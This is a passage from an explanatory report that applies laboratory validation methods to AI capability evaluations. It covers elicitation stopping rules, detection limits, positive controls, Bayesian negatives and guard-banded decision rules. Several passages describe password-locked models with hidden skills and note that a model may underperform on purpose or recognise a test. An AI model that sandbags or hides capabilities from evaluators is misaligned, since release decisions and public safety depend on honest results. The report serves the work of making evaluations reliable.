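*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. A laboratory can still validate a rule for when to stop, provided the rule is definite enough for a second person to apply.

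The simplest rule is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. AISI is working on a version of this, which it calls the minimum informative budget. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if its slope over the last doubling of tokens is below one point per tenfold increase, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This threshold is stricter when there are fewer tasks. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one late success adds 0.2 points and the curve still counts as flat, but a second makes it count as rising. With the 12 FrontierMath problems, a single late success adds 1.7 points, which is enough for the curve to count as rising. On AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so by this rule even that budget was too small.

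A flat curve can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on a long simulated attack, apparently because it could get no further, while the much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off because it had completed most of the steps. In other cases the cause may be a time limit or a harness that handles memory badly, and a different harness would make the curve rise again.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. But suppose that 100 attempts at 10 million tokens cost $2 each and 20 succeed, while 100 attempts at 50 million tokens cost $8 each and 30 succeed. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $27, so the rule selects the smaller budget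 even though the larger one produces 50% more successes. An attacker trying to break into a bank would be willing to pay $27. The rule is therefore useful for estimating what a typical user would spend, but much less useful for finding the limit of what the model can do.

METR (2024) gives an example protocol with a rule for when to stop tuning prompts and tools. The protocol sorts failures by how easily more work would fix them. The evaluator must always fix spurious failures, such as refusals and software bugs. Real failures include wrong reasoning about a difficult concept. Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix for one task might cause trouble in others. The evaluator stops tuning after removing the spurious failures and dealing with either every other major type or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts of the remaining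 failures and check that the rule allowed each one to remain. Such a review is feasible on a large scale, since AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use.

METR's protocol allows repairs on the final tasks too if the failure is spurious. That is sensible when a server has crashed, but an evaluator that reruns only failed attempts gives the model extra chances. The evaluator should rerun every attempt the fault affected, including successful ones.

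METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" because it had not yet run a full evaluation using them. It suggested gathering evidence by applying the whole procedure to a well-understood reference model, then asking a second team to try to improve on the first team's score. This would be a proper validation experiment if the evaluator set a target beforehand, such as the second team gaining no more than five points in two weeks. Meeting the target would show that competent people following the procedure get similar scores, though both teams could still have missed the same thing.

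An evaluator could also base the stopping rule on the attackers it is worried about. AISI uses elicitation to model attackers who differ in skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The measurand might then be what two engineers can elicit from the model in four weeks with $50,000 of tokens. This gives elicitation a definite end, and a second pair of engineers can repeat it. It is hard to choose a pair that represents the attackers, because nobody knows how much effort attackers will make, and a widely released model faces thousands of users who share what works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers making more effort than any likely attacker, but judges that this would probably be too conservative a use of time.

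### A margin for what the evaluator missed

An evaluator that can't show it elicited a model's full capability can state how much it may have missed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins when making decisions. A lower bound alone is not much help, because if a model scores "at least 40 per cent", its true score could be 41 or 90. The evaluator therefore has to give the margin as a number and justify it.

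Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should require developers to state openly the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They doubt that developers can currently justify many of these assumptions. METR's protocol has evaluators sign declarations that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. It recommends checking both declarations later by comparing the projected performance with what the model achieved.

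Retesting the same checkpoints later with better prompts and tools is the most promising way to validate a margin. Suppose an evaluator attached a margin of 15 points to each of 20 scores, and a year later better prompts and tools had raised six of the scores by more than 15 points. The margin would have failed 30 per cent of the time, and the evaluator would have to widen it. A record like this could also replace the guessed range for elicitation in the uncertainty budget worked out earlier. Developers would have to keep the checkpoints available for a year, and someone would have to fund the retesting.

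One margin will probably not suit all models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread around the average gain from larger budgets was nearly as large as the gain. A margin also goes out of date. AISI lists new agent frameworks and elicitation methods among the outside developments that can give users more capability from an existing model. A margin should therefore have an expiry date, as a certified solution does.

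### What an outside evaluator cannot try

Some elicitation methods require more access than an ordinary customer has, and an outside evaluator may have only customer access. A test through the ordinary interface can show what a paying customer could do with the model, but not what a thief with a copy of the parameters could do, because the thief can retrain the model.

*The Elicitation Game* tested how much elicitation matters by building models with hidden capabilities. Some showed a skill only when the prompt contained a password. Prompting techniques brought out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, did not. Only fine-tuning (further training on examples) recovered the code-writing skill of a new type of model built for the study. An evaluator who used only prompts would have reported that this model could not write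 the code. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. Hidden capabilities also serve as positive controls, which are covered in the next section.

Refusals are a simpler problem. Suppose that in 500 attempts a model succeeds 200 times and refuses 60 times. The score is 40 per cent if refusals count as failures, 45 per cent if the evaluator discards them, and 52 per cent if they all count as successes. With a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the evaluator could check which score is most accurate. Without that version, it should report the range of 40 to 52 per cent and explain why. METR classes refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them, but the evaluator may not have the access needed for fine-tuning.

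An evaluator needs money more than permission to use large token budgets. AISI's average cost at the 50-million-token limit was about $10 per attempt, so the invented evaluator's final run of 500 attempts would cost around $5,000. Tuning would cost more, because trying 20 prompts once on each of the 145 tuning tasks takes 2,900 attempts, or about $29,000. A poorly funded evaluator will be tempted to tune with a small token budget and score with a large one, but the prompt that works best in short attempts may not work best in long ones.

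Evaluators' legal access to models may improve in Europe. The AI Act mentions access through the developer's interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that welcomed the change, draft EU rules specify that these means include the model's parameters, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider's own employees have. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from a British defence think tank, lists theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model and its use as a weapon as dangers of deeper access. As a compromise, the developer can fine-tune the model to the evaluator's instructions, though the evaluator then relies on the developer to do it well. Whatever the arrangement, the evaluator's level of access belongs in the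 report beside the score, because it limits what the evaluator could have found.

### Can an assessor examine a craft?

AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its protocol treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms maintained by a working group. On this view, no written procedure captures what a good elicitor does, so validating the procedure misses the skill that produces the score.

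Other accredited tests also depend on skill that is hard to write down. A technician who inspects welds with ultrasound moves the probe by hand and must distinguish the echo of a crack from that of the weld's own shape. The procedure fixes the frequency and the angles, but two people following it can find different cracks. Laboratories therefore require technicians to find known flaws in practice pieces before working alone. Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to set competence requirements for everyone who influences the results, authorise people for particular work and monitor them afterwards. Penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owners' permission, are a closer comparison to people who elicit AI capabilities.

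Evaluators could be examined on elicitation much as weld inspectors are examined on finding cracks, but this would only partly solve the problem. A weld examiner knows where the cracks are because someone put them there or cut the weld open, whereas no comparable inspection of a model shows the most it can do. An examiner could approximate this knowledge by using an older model that many teams have worked on for a year. The candidate would have a week to test the model on unpublished tasks, and the examiner would compare the result with the best that the other teams had achieved on the same tasks. A candidate who reached 35 per cent where others had reached 60 would not be ready to report on a new model.

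A pass would also go out of date sooner than a weld inspector's certificate. Steel changes little from year to year, but models increasingly manage their own memory and plan their own work, so elicitation techniques that helped a 2024 model may be useless or harmful with a 2026 one. The evaluator would have to retest its staff whenever a new generation of models behaved differently enough, and keep the results available to assessors.

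## Can a test show that a model lacks a capability?

Customers often ask evaluators yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model can break into a company's network without human help. One legitimate success is enough to answer yes. But a capable model can fail for many reasons, such as weak elicitation, so failures alone cannot prove that the answer is no. To answer no, the evaluator has to show that its test would probably have found the capability if the model had it.

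Laboratories that test food and drugs for bacteria have the same problem. USP, which publishes quality standards for medicines in the United States, warned in an older chapter on microbiological methods that finding no microorganisms does not mean there are none. A result of "no growth" means only that the laboratory detected none in that sample under the specified conditions.

### How laboratories validate a yes-or-no test

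Chemists call a test that sorts samples into classes a qualitative analysis. Eurachem's guide to validating such tests is *Assessment of performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis*, which also has a German edition, *Bewertung von qualitativen Analysen* (2023). The laboratory runs the test on positive cases, which have the property, and negative cases, which do not, and counts the errors. The guide gives this example:

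| | Property present | Property absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 228 | 1 | 229 |
| Test negative | 5 | 300 | 305 |
| Total | 233 | 301 | 534 |

This section applies sensitivity and specificity, used earlier to measure a grader's errors, to a whole test. The test's sensitivity is 228 out of 233, or about 98 per cent, and its specificity is 300 out of 301, or 99.7 per cent. It missed 5 of the 233 positive cases, a false negative rate of 2.1 per cent.

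People sometimes report the same five misses as 1.6 per cent of the negative results or 0.9 per cent of all the tests. Only the 2.1 per cent figure, the share of positive cases missed, stays the same when the mix of positive and negative cases changes. If the laboratory tested 900 positive and 100 negative cases with the same method, about 16 per cent of its negative results would be wrong.

The laboratory has to know which cases are positive without relying on the test it is validating. Sometimes it knows from where the samples came from, such as soil from a polluted site. It can also make positive cases by spiking, which means adding the substance to the same kind of material as the real samples, such as adding a pesticide to fruit. For complicated samples that nobody can imitate, it may count a case as positive if a confirmatory method and another method both find the substance. Eurachem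 warns that published error rates can be too optimistic if the samples used to measure them were far from the threshold and free of interference.

How often a test detects something usually depends on how much of it there is. AOAC's *Proposed Use of a 50 % Limit of Detection Value* (2005), from an association that validates methods for testing food, has a worked example in which ten laboratories each test three portions of food at every level of contamination:

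| Average number of live cells in a 25-gram portion | Portions that tested positive |
|---|---|
| 4.6 | 30 of 30 |
| 2.3 | 27 of 30 |
| 1.15 | 21 of 30 |
| 0.625 | 13 of 30 |
| 0.313 | 6 of 30 |
| 0.157 | 1 of 30 |
| None | 0 of 10 |

These results form an S-shaped curve when plotted. The LOD50, the level that the test detects half the time, is 0.76 cells per portion here, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.575 to 0.875. AOAC uses this midpoint because laboratories can estimate it more precisely than a point near the top or bottom of the curve. For example, a result of 30 out of 30 would look the same at 5 cells per portion as at 500. Uhlig and Gowik (2018) also read a second limit from such a curve, the LOD95, which the test detects 95 per cent of the time.

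Even a perfect method would produce some misses. If portions contain one cell on average, about 37 per cent of them will contain none by chance, and these will test negative.

Bacteria of one species also differ, so a test that finds one strain may miss another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2019) asks a laboratory developing a method to test it on 50 strains of the target organism, if that many are available, and on 30 strains of other organisms that it should not detect. The laboratory also tests food with at least three levels of added bacteria: none, a level at which only some samples test positive, and a level ten times higher than that.

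A yes-or-no result has no plus-or-minus interval. AOAC's *STWG Executive Summary* (2006) treats its uncertainty as the probability of reporting an incorrect result, and ILAC, as noted earlier, accepts such probabilities in place of an interval. According to Eurachem, accredited laboratories do not currently have to state the uncertainty of qualitative results. An accredited evaluator might therefore be able to report that a model lacks a capability without giving a false negative rate, but it would still need some evidence about that rate to claim its method was valid.

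### Ten attempts and a detection limit

In an AI evaluation, the model's success rate on a task can take the place of the number of bacteria. Suppose the evaluator makes n attempts and reports the capability as present if any of them succeeds. A model that succeeds with probability p escapes detection only if all n attempts fail, so:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives a detection curve for any number of attempts, and the two limits follow from it:

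| Attempts | Success rate that the test detects half the time | Success rate that it detects 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 63% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 26% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The last column also gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures and no successes. The evaluator finds it by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 50 failures in 50 attempts, the rule gives an upper bound of 6 per cent, and the exact figure is 5.8. The rule is less accurate with ten attempts, giving 30 per cent where the exact figure is 26.

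A short test can miss a capability. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished a simulated 32-step network attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 30 per cent, three attempts would all fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, and an evaluator that ran only those three could wrongly conclude that the model cannot finish the attack. Getting that risk below 5 per cent takes nine attempts.

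The 30 per cent figure is itself very uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts. The usual 95 per cent interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. If the true success rate were 11 per cent, three attempts would all fail 71 per cent of the time, and all ten of AISI's attempts would have failed 32 per cent of the time.

The number of attempts should depend on the success rate that would worry the customer. An attacker who can easily retry does not need a reliable model, since one that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Ten failures do almost nothing to rule out such a model. The evaluator should therefore state in advance the success rate that counts as having the capability, as a regulator sets a limit for lead. If that rate is 1 per cent, the test needs about 300 attempts per task. At $10 per attempt,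 roughly what AISI paid at its largest token budget, this costs $3,000 for one task and $150,000 for the invented set of 50.

Measuring partial progress can reduce the number of attempts such a test needs. Many chemical tests that end in yes or no start from a number, such as the strength of a signal, and Eurachem allows laboratories to estimate error rates by modelling how that number varies. This can save them thousands of experiments, but a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution can lead them to underestimate the error rate. For a 32-step attack, the number would be how many steps the model completed in each attempt. A model that stops after 28, 30 and 31 steps in three attempts seems much closer to success than one that stops at step 6 every time, although neither has succeeded. This comparison can mislead because one step may be far harder than the rest. A model that completes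 31 steps every time may be unable to do the last one, or may need one more hint.

### Why more attempts stop helping

The calculations so far treat each attempt as an independent trial. Ten attempts by one model share the same checkpoint, prompt, harness and token budget, and differ only through random sampling and small variations in serving. The rule of three therefore puts an upper bound on the success rate of further attempts with the same set-up. It gives no bound for later attempts by someone with a better prompt, another tool or more patience, which are usually the attempts the customer is worried about.

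Anything that blocks the model in one attempt, such as a missing tool or a prompt it misreads, is likely to block it in all of them. A model may also underperform on purpose or notice that it is being tested.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that something in the set-up completely hides the capability, and that otherwise the model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts. The test then misses the capability 47 per cent of the time with three attempts, 22 per cent with ten and 20 per cent with a hundred. More attempts cannot bring the miss rate below 20 per cent, because they don't fix the set-up. Yet after a hundred failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 per cent on the model's success rate.

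After very many failed attempts, an evaluator has mostly ruled out bad luck as the reason a model failed, but the evaluator may still have made a mistake. The same problem arises with DNA evidence. *Assessment of Performance and Uncertainty in Qualitative Chemical Analysis* (Hibbert, Teo and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop where a speaker gave an example in which the evidence was 400 trillion times more likely if the stain came from the suspect than if it came from an unrelated stranger. Someone objected in the discussion that human error in the laboratory must be more probable than a coincidence that rare.

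Splitting attempts between several set-ups helps more than adding attempts to one. In the example, 50 attempts with one set-up miss the capability 20 per cent of the time. Ten attempts with each of five set-ups would miss it about 0.05 per cent of the time if the faults were independent. Faults are rarely independent, because engineers in one team tend to overlook the same things, and a model that withholds a skill in one set-up may well withhold it in the next. The real miss rate lies somewhere between the two figures. The evaluator can't find it by calculation alone and has to try the test on models known to have the capability.

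### What is a spiked sample for AI?

A positive control is a sample known to have a property, which a laboratory uses to show that its test can detect that property. A food laboratory can make one by adding bacteria to cheese. AI evaluators have several substitutes for positive controls, but none is as good.

The easiest positive control is a stronger model. Mythos Preview has finished The Last Ones, so AISI knows that a model can complete the simulation with the tools provided. If a new model fails in the same harness, AISI can at least rule out a broken simulation as the cause. But using a much stronger model is like checking a test for bacteria on cheese with 500 cells in every portion, which almost any method would detect. It provides little evidence about whether the evaluation would detect the capability in a model that can only just do the task, which is the hard case. A set of models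 with a range of abilities would be better because some of them would fall on the steep part of the detection curve. Evaluators of the newest models may have no stronger model to use.

This is also somewhat circular, because evaluators know the stronger model has the capability only because a test found it. The rule that two methods must agree would help. If a model finishes the simulated attack and human experts also see it break into a different practice network, the evaluator has good grounds for calling the model a positive case.

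Fine-tuning comes closer to spiking. The evaluator trains a model on examples of a skill it lacks until it has the skill, then checks whether the standard procedure detects it. Starting from the model under test also limits the matrix effect described earlier, because the new skill is added to the model's other behaviors. The evaluator could vary the number of training examples to make stronger and weaker controls.

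The number of training examples does not work like a concentration, however, because doubling it does not double the skill. The evaluator would have to measure each control's success rate separately before drawing a detection curve. A skill learned from a few hundred similar examples may also be easier to bring out than one the model picked up during its original training. Fine-tuning needs more access than many outside evaluators have, and nobody should train a model to be dangerous just to check a test. Evaluators would have to use a harmless skill of similar difficulty instead, such as attacking programs written in an invented language used only in the laboratory.

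In 2024, researchers began building password-locked models, which are trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. These models can serve as controls because an evaluator can enter the password and confirm that the skill is there. When a model fails naturally, the evaluator can only guess whether it has the skill. *The Elicitation Game*, described in the previous section, was in effect a validation study with such controls. An evaluation that relied on prompts would have had a sensitivity of zero for the model whose code-writing skill only fine-tuning recovered.

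A lock that researchers install to hide a capability may be easier or harder to open than whatever hides one in an ordinary model. Finding every locked skill shows that an evaluator can open that kind of lock, but not that the evaluator would notice a faulty tool. A stronger model is a more useful control for that.

An evaluator should therefore use several kinds of control, just as the FDA asks for many strains, and report the results for each kind separately. Eurachem recommends separate tables of counts where a method performs differently in different parts of its scope. An average over easy and hard controls would depend mostly on how many of each the evaluator chose.

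The trial should also be blind. Suppose one team prepares twelve models, six with an implanted skill and six given the same amount of training on unrelated material. It gives them code names and hands them to a second team, which runs the standard procedure and reports which ones have the skill. Without the six models that lack the skill, a team that called every model capable would appear to have a perfect test.

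### How many positive controls are enough?

Eurachem advises laboratories to set an acceptable false result rate before testing and then run enough tests to check it. If a test detects exactly 95 per cent of positive cases, the chance that it detects all of 59 is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8 per cent. A laboratory that detects 59 out of 59 can therefore claim a sensitivity of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. To claim at least 99 per cent sensitivity with the same confidence, it would need to detect 299 out of 299.

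These minimum numbers allow no misses. With one miss, the claim of 95 per cent needs 93 controls. Even a test with a true detection rate of 98 per cent has only a 30 per cent chance of getting 59 out of 59, so an evaluator should plan for more controls than the minimum to reduce the risk that a good test fails by chance.

Estimating an error rate takes many more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Eurachem suggests five to ten times the minimum for even a rough estimate. According to Hibbert and colleagues, reliably measuring a false positive rate of 1 per cent requires at least 1,500 tests on negative cases, about five times the minimum of 299.

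No evaluator has 59 suitable models. Testing one control model 59 times would show only how reliably the test detects the capability in that model. The FDA does not let a laboratory test one strain 50 times in place of 50 strains, because the method must also detect strains that were not tested. Models from one developer, or fine-tuned copies of one model, are also so closely related that they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

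Small numbers of controls support only weak claims. *Eurachem/CITAC Guide “Assessment of Performance and Uncertainty in Qualitative Chemical Analysis”* (2022), a review of the guide for medical laboratories, calculates that 10 detections out of 10 give a lower limit of 72 per cent for sensitivity, and 20 out of 20 give 84 per cent. These limits are slightly lower than the rule behind the number 59 would give, because they come from a two-sided interval. Six out of six gives a limit of about 61 per cent. If the blind trial above found five of the six implanted skills, the interval for its sensitivity would be 44 to 97 per cent.

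Eurachem suggests that laboratories whose tests are few or expensive, as AI evaluators' are, run every test in parallel with a confirmatory one and recalculate the error rates from time to time. It also recommends slipping blanks and known positive samples in among the routine ones. An AI evaluator could include one or two disguised control models in each round of testing and keep a running count. If it tested ten models a year with two controls each time, it would have 20 control results after one year and 60 after three. Changing the method during those years would weaken the total, because the early results would come from a test the evaluator no longer runs.

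The target for sensitivity should depend on who a miss would harm. The same review contrasts a blood bank, which puts sensitivity first because a missed infection passes to a patient, with a pathology laboratory, which can retest the same person without harming anyone else. A capability evaluation that informs a release decision is closer to the blood bank. If the evaluator misses a dangerous skill, other people bear most of the harm, and the developer cannot always withdraw a model after release, especially if it has published the parameters.

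Evaluators usually check successes more carefully than failures, which makes false negatives harder to catch. They read the transcript of a surprising success to see whether the model cheated, but they may not look closely at an expected failure. Many laboratories work in a similar way, with a quick screening test followed by a slower test to confirm the positives. The FDA tolerates slightly more false positives in methods that have not yet gone through a full trial in several laboratories, because confirmation will follow. Because negatives are not retested, Eurachem stresses that the screening stage must have a low false negative rate if only its positives go forward. An evaluator that uses multiple-choice questions to decide which models get a more expensive hands-on test should therefore apply positive controls to the questions too.

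### What a negative result leaves

The probability that a model has a capability after a negative result depends on how probable the capability was before the test, as well as on the test's sensitivity. A Eurachem leaflet illustrates the effect of prior probability with positive results from a rapid COVID test, which detects 81 per cent of infections and gives a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of healthy people. On an island where 1 per cent of people are infected, someone who tests positive has a 62 per cent probability of having the virus. On a ship where 7 per cent are infected, the probability is 92 per cent.

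The formula for a negative result, from Bayes' theorem, is:

remaining probability = prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity]

The prior is the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model can carry out some attack, and uses a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and the test would miss 60 of them. It would correctly give a negative result for 665 of the other 700. A negative result would be wrong in 60 cases out of 725, or 8 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the test would miss 150, and a negative result would be wrong in 150 cases out of 815, or 18 per cent.

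The table gives the remaining probability for other priors, with the specificity still at 0.95:

| Probability before the test | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 18% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 55% | 33% | 11% |

Specificity has little effect here, since raising it from 0.95 to 1 would lower the 8.3 per cent only to 7.9. An evaluator that wants more reliable negative results should put its effort into missing fewer capabilities, though it still has to limit false alarms to keep its positive results reliable.

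The probability that a model has a capability despite a negative test result depends heavily on the prior, which tends to rise. Each generation of models is stronger than the last, so a capability that was improbable two years ago may now be more likely than not. If the prior rose from 10 to 70 per cent while the test's sensitivity stayed at 0.8, that probability would rise from 2 to 33 per cent. In practice the sensitivity may also fall, if an old harness suits new models less.

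Choosing the prior is a matter of judgement, and two experts may honestly choose 10 and 70 per cent. Eurachem acknowledges that reliable priors are often missing and that assuming even odds is not always reasonable. An evaluator can avoid the choice by reporting the likelihood ratio of a negative result, which is the specificity divided by the false negative rate. Readers can multiply their own prior odds that the model lacks the capability by this ratio to get their updated odds. With a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.8, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.2, or 4.75. On a scale for forensic evidence that Eurachem reproduces, a ratio between 2 and 10 counts as weak support. Raising the sensitivity to 0.95 raises the ratio to 19, which counts as moderate support.

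Strong support on that scale starts at 1,000, which requires a test that misses fewer than one capable model in a thousand. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take more than 3,000 positive controls without a miss, so capability evaluations will not reach that level through controls alone.

A second test can add support only if it misses capabilities for different reasons than the first. Two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.8, would together miss 4 per cent of capable models, and if both were negative, the 30 per cent prior would fall to about 2 per cent. If both used the same harness and were affected by the same fault, the second would add almost nothing and the probability would stay near 8 per cent. Eurachem allows a laboratory to multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. In AI evaluation, a small study in which people work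 with the model on a realistic problem would probably be a better second test than another automated set of tasks.

Uncertainty about the sensitivity also affects the probability that a model has the capability after a negative result. The blind trial found five skills out of six, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. With a prior of 30 per cent and a specificity of 0.95, that probability would be between 1 and 20 per cent. Six controls are much better than none, but a customer who would accept 5 per cent and refuse 15 could not decide with a range that wide.

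Eurachem permits laboratories to call a result inconclusive when the evidence is too weak to classify it as positive or negative, and evaluators should use that option too. If a model fails every task but the test also misses most of its positive controls, the result is inconclusive, because the test often fails to detect the capability in models that have it. If the test detects most of the controls, the evaluator can report a negative result with its conditions, much as USP recommends for bacteria. For example, the evaluator could state that the model had no successes in 50 attempts per task with the harness and budget used, that the detection limit was about 6 per cent per attempt, and that the test detected five of six control models in the same month.

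## How should uncertainty enter a verdict about a danger threshold?

Customers who must decide whether to release a model, or how closely to guard it, usually want a verdict as well as a score. To reach a verdict, the evaluator compares the score with a threshold, the capability level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Because the score is uncertain, it can fall below the threshold even when the model's true success rate is above it. A decision rule specifies how the evaluator accounts for that possibility.

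ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), which Global ACI now numbers TECH-1-002, set out what ISO/IEC 17025 requires for pass or fail verdicts. When a customer asks for one, the laboratory must define the limit and the decision rule, and agree the rule with the customer unless the limit already comes with one. It must also document the risk of a wrong verdict under the rule and name the rule in its report. ILAC expects the laboratory and customer to agree on the rule before the measurement, since the choice of rule can change the verdict, as it did in the invented tap water example.

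### Simple acceptance and guard bands

The simplest rule passes every result on the right side of the limit, however close. ILAC calls it simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because a result exactly at the limit leaves a 50 per cent chance that the true value is on the wrong side. The alternative is a guard band, a margin w between the limit and the highest result that passes:

acceptance limit = threshold − w, where w = r × U

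U is the expanded uncertainty, and the customer chooses the multiplier r. The chance that a passing item is really over the limit stays below 5 per cent with r = 0.83, below 2.5 per cent with r = 1, and below one in a million with r = 3. These figures assume normally distributed errors and a limit on only one side.

In the invented evaluator's uncertainty budget, the score was 0.475 with a standard uncertainty of 0.075, so the expanded uncertainty U is 0.15. The table shows the verdict each of four rules gives for this score if the developer's threshold is a success rate of 0.55.

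| Rule | Score must be under | Highest chance of wrongly passing a model | Verdict on 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band of U | 0.40 | 2.5% | Not shown to be below the threshold |
| Guard band of 0.83U | 0.43 | 5% | Not shown to be below the threshold |
| Simple acceptance | 0.55 | 50% | Below the threshold |
| Guard band of U on the far side of the threshold | 0.70 | 97.5% | Below the threshold |

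The second row applies the one-sided 95 per cent rule, which has a guard band of 1.645 × 0.075, or 0.12. This puts the upper limit for the model's success rate at 0.60, above the threshold. Under simple acceptance, the evaluator would report that the model is below the threshold, with a 16 per cent chance of being wrong.

ISO/IEC 17025 would allow that report. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2023) makes simple acceptance the testing company's default and leaves uncertainty out of the test report. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) is stricter and explains why simple acceptance criteria alone cannot define a valid decision rule. ILAC's example of simple acceptance also requires the expanded uncertainty to be less than a third of the permitted range. The invented evaluation meets this condition, because its expanded uncertainty of 0.15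 is 27 per cent of the permitted range of 0.55. Accreditation would therefore require the evaluator to state its decision rule, but not to choose a cautious one.

An evaluator can also report close results separately from clear passes and fails. ILAC describes a scheme with four outcomes and a guard band of U, in which a result between 0.40 and 0.55 would be a "conditional pass" and one between 0.55 and 0.70 a "conditional fail". The invented model would get a conditional pass. This is more informative than a plain pass or fail, provided someone has decided beforehand what a conditional pass leads to. If the developer treats a conditional pass as a pass, the rule is the same as simple acceptance.

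Running more tasks might not be enough for the model to pass. If the score stayed at 0.475, the standard uncertainty would have to be below 0.046 to pass the model under the 95 per cent rule. The grader and elicitation together already contribute 0.053 in the budget, so even with unlimited tasks the upper limit would be about 0.56. The evaluator would have to improve its grader or find better evidence about elicitation.

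A guard band also protects only against the uncertainty that the evaluator has counted. The second evaluator in the earlier example left out the uncertainty from elicitation and reported 0.40 ± 0.07. Its upper limit would be 0.46, and the model would pass easily. That verdict would be sound if the threshold referred to those 50 tasks with that set-up, but not if it referred to what a skilled attacker could get from the model. The threshold therefore has to be defined as carefully as the score.

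### Whose risk is it?

According to ILAC, the recipients of a verdict specify the decision rule, so they take the risk that the verdict is wrong. This makes sense for a factory that sends its gauges out for calibration, because the factory bears the cost whether a strict rule fails good gauges or a lax one passes bad gauges that spoil its products.

A developer that commissions a capability evaluation bears most of the consequences of a false alarm, such as a delayed release, while people outside the company bear much of the harm from a false pass. If the developer chooses the decision rule, it therefore has a reason to prefer simple acceptance. Under ILAC's guide, laboratories must follow any decision rule that legislation mandates, so a regulator could set the guard band on behalf of the people who bear the risk.

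Regulators in other fields have used guard bands to protect whichever party they thought needed it. In anti-doping tests for substances with a threshold, the World Anti-Doping Agency adds the guard band to the threshold, so a result slightly over the threshold does not count against the athlete. Police who measure a car's speed may need near certainty that the driver broke the limit, and ILAC cites an example at 99.9 per cent. A developer that declared a model dangerous only after overwhelming evidence would be giving the model the same benefit of the doubt that athletes and drivers get, as in the last row of the table.

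The anti-doping rule also uses the same guard band for every laboratory. The agency bases it on the largest uncertainty it accepts, usually estimated from rounds of testing in which many laboratories take part. If each AI evaluator used its own uncertainty, one that left elicitation out of its uncertainty budget would get a narrower guard band and pass more models. A fixed guard band would remove that incentive, but setting one would require data from several evaluators on the same models, and little of that exists.

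ILAC also distinguishes the risk of a wrong verdict on one item from the average risk over many. A customer whose instruments rarely come close to the limit can accept a result near it, because most of its passing instruments are well inside the limit and the average risk stays low. A developer can't rely on that average for new AI models, because results near a threshold become more likely as capabilities rise. It should therefore consider the risk for the particular model.

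### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level, and it defines Critical for cybersecurity without a numerical threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

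OpenAI reached its verdict on GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold.

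"Cannot rule out" works much like a guard band, because OpenAI acted before it had shown that Astra was over the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training. But it did not say how unlikely Critical capability must be to count as ruled out, so an outsider cannot tell whether a 5 per cent chance would have led to the same steps or whether it would have taken a 40 per cent chance.

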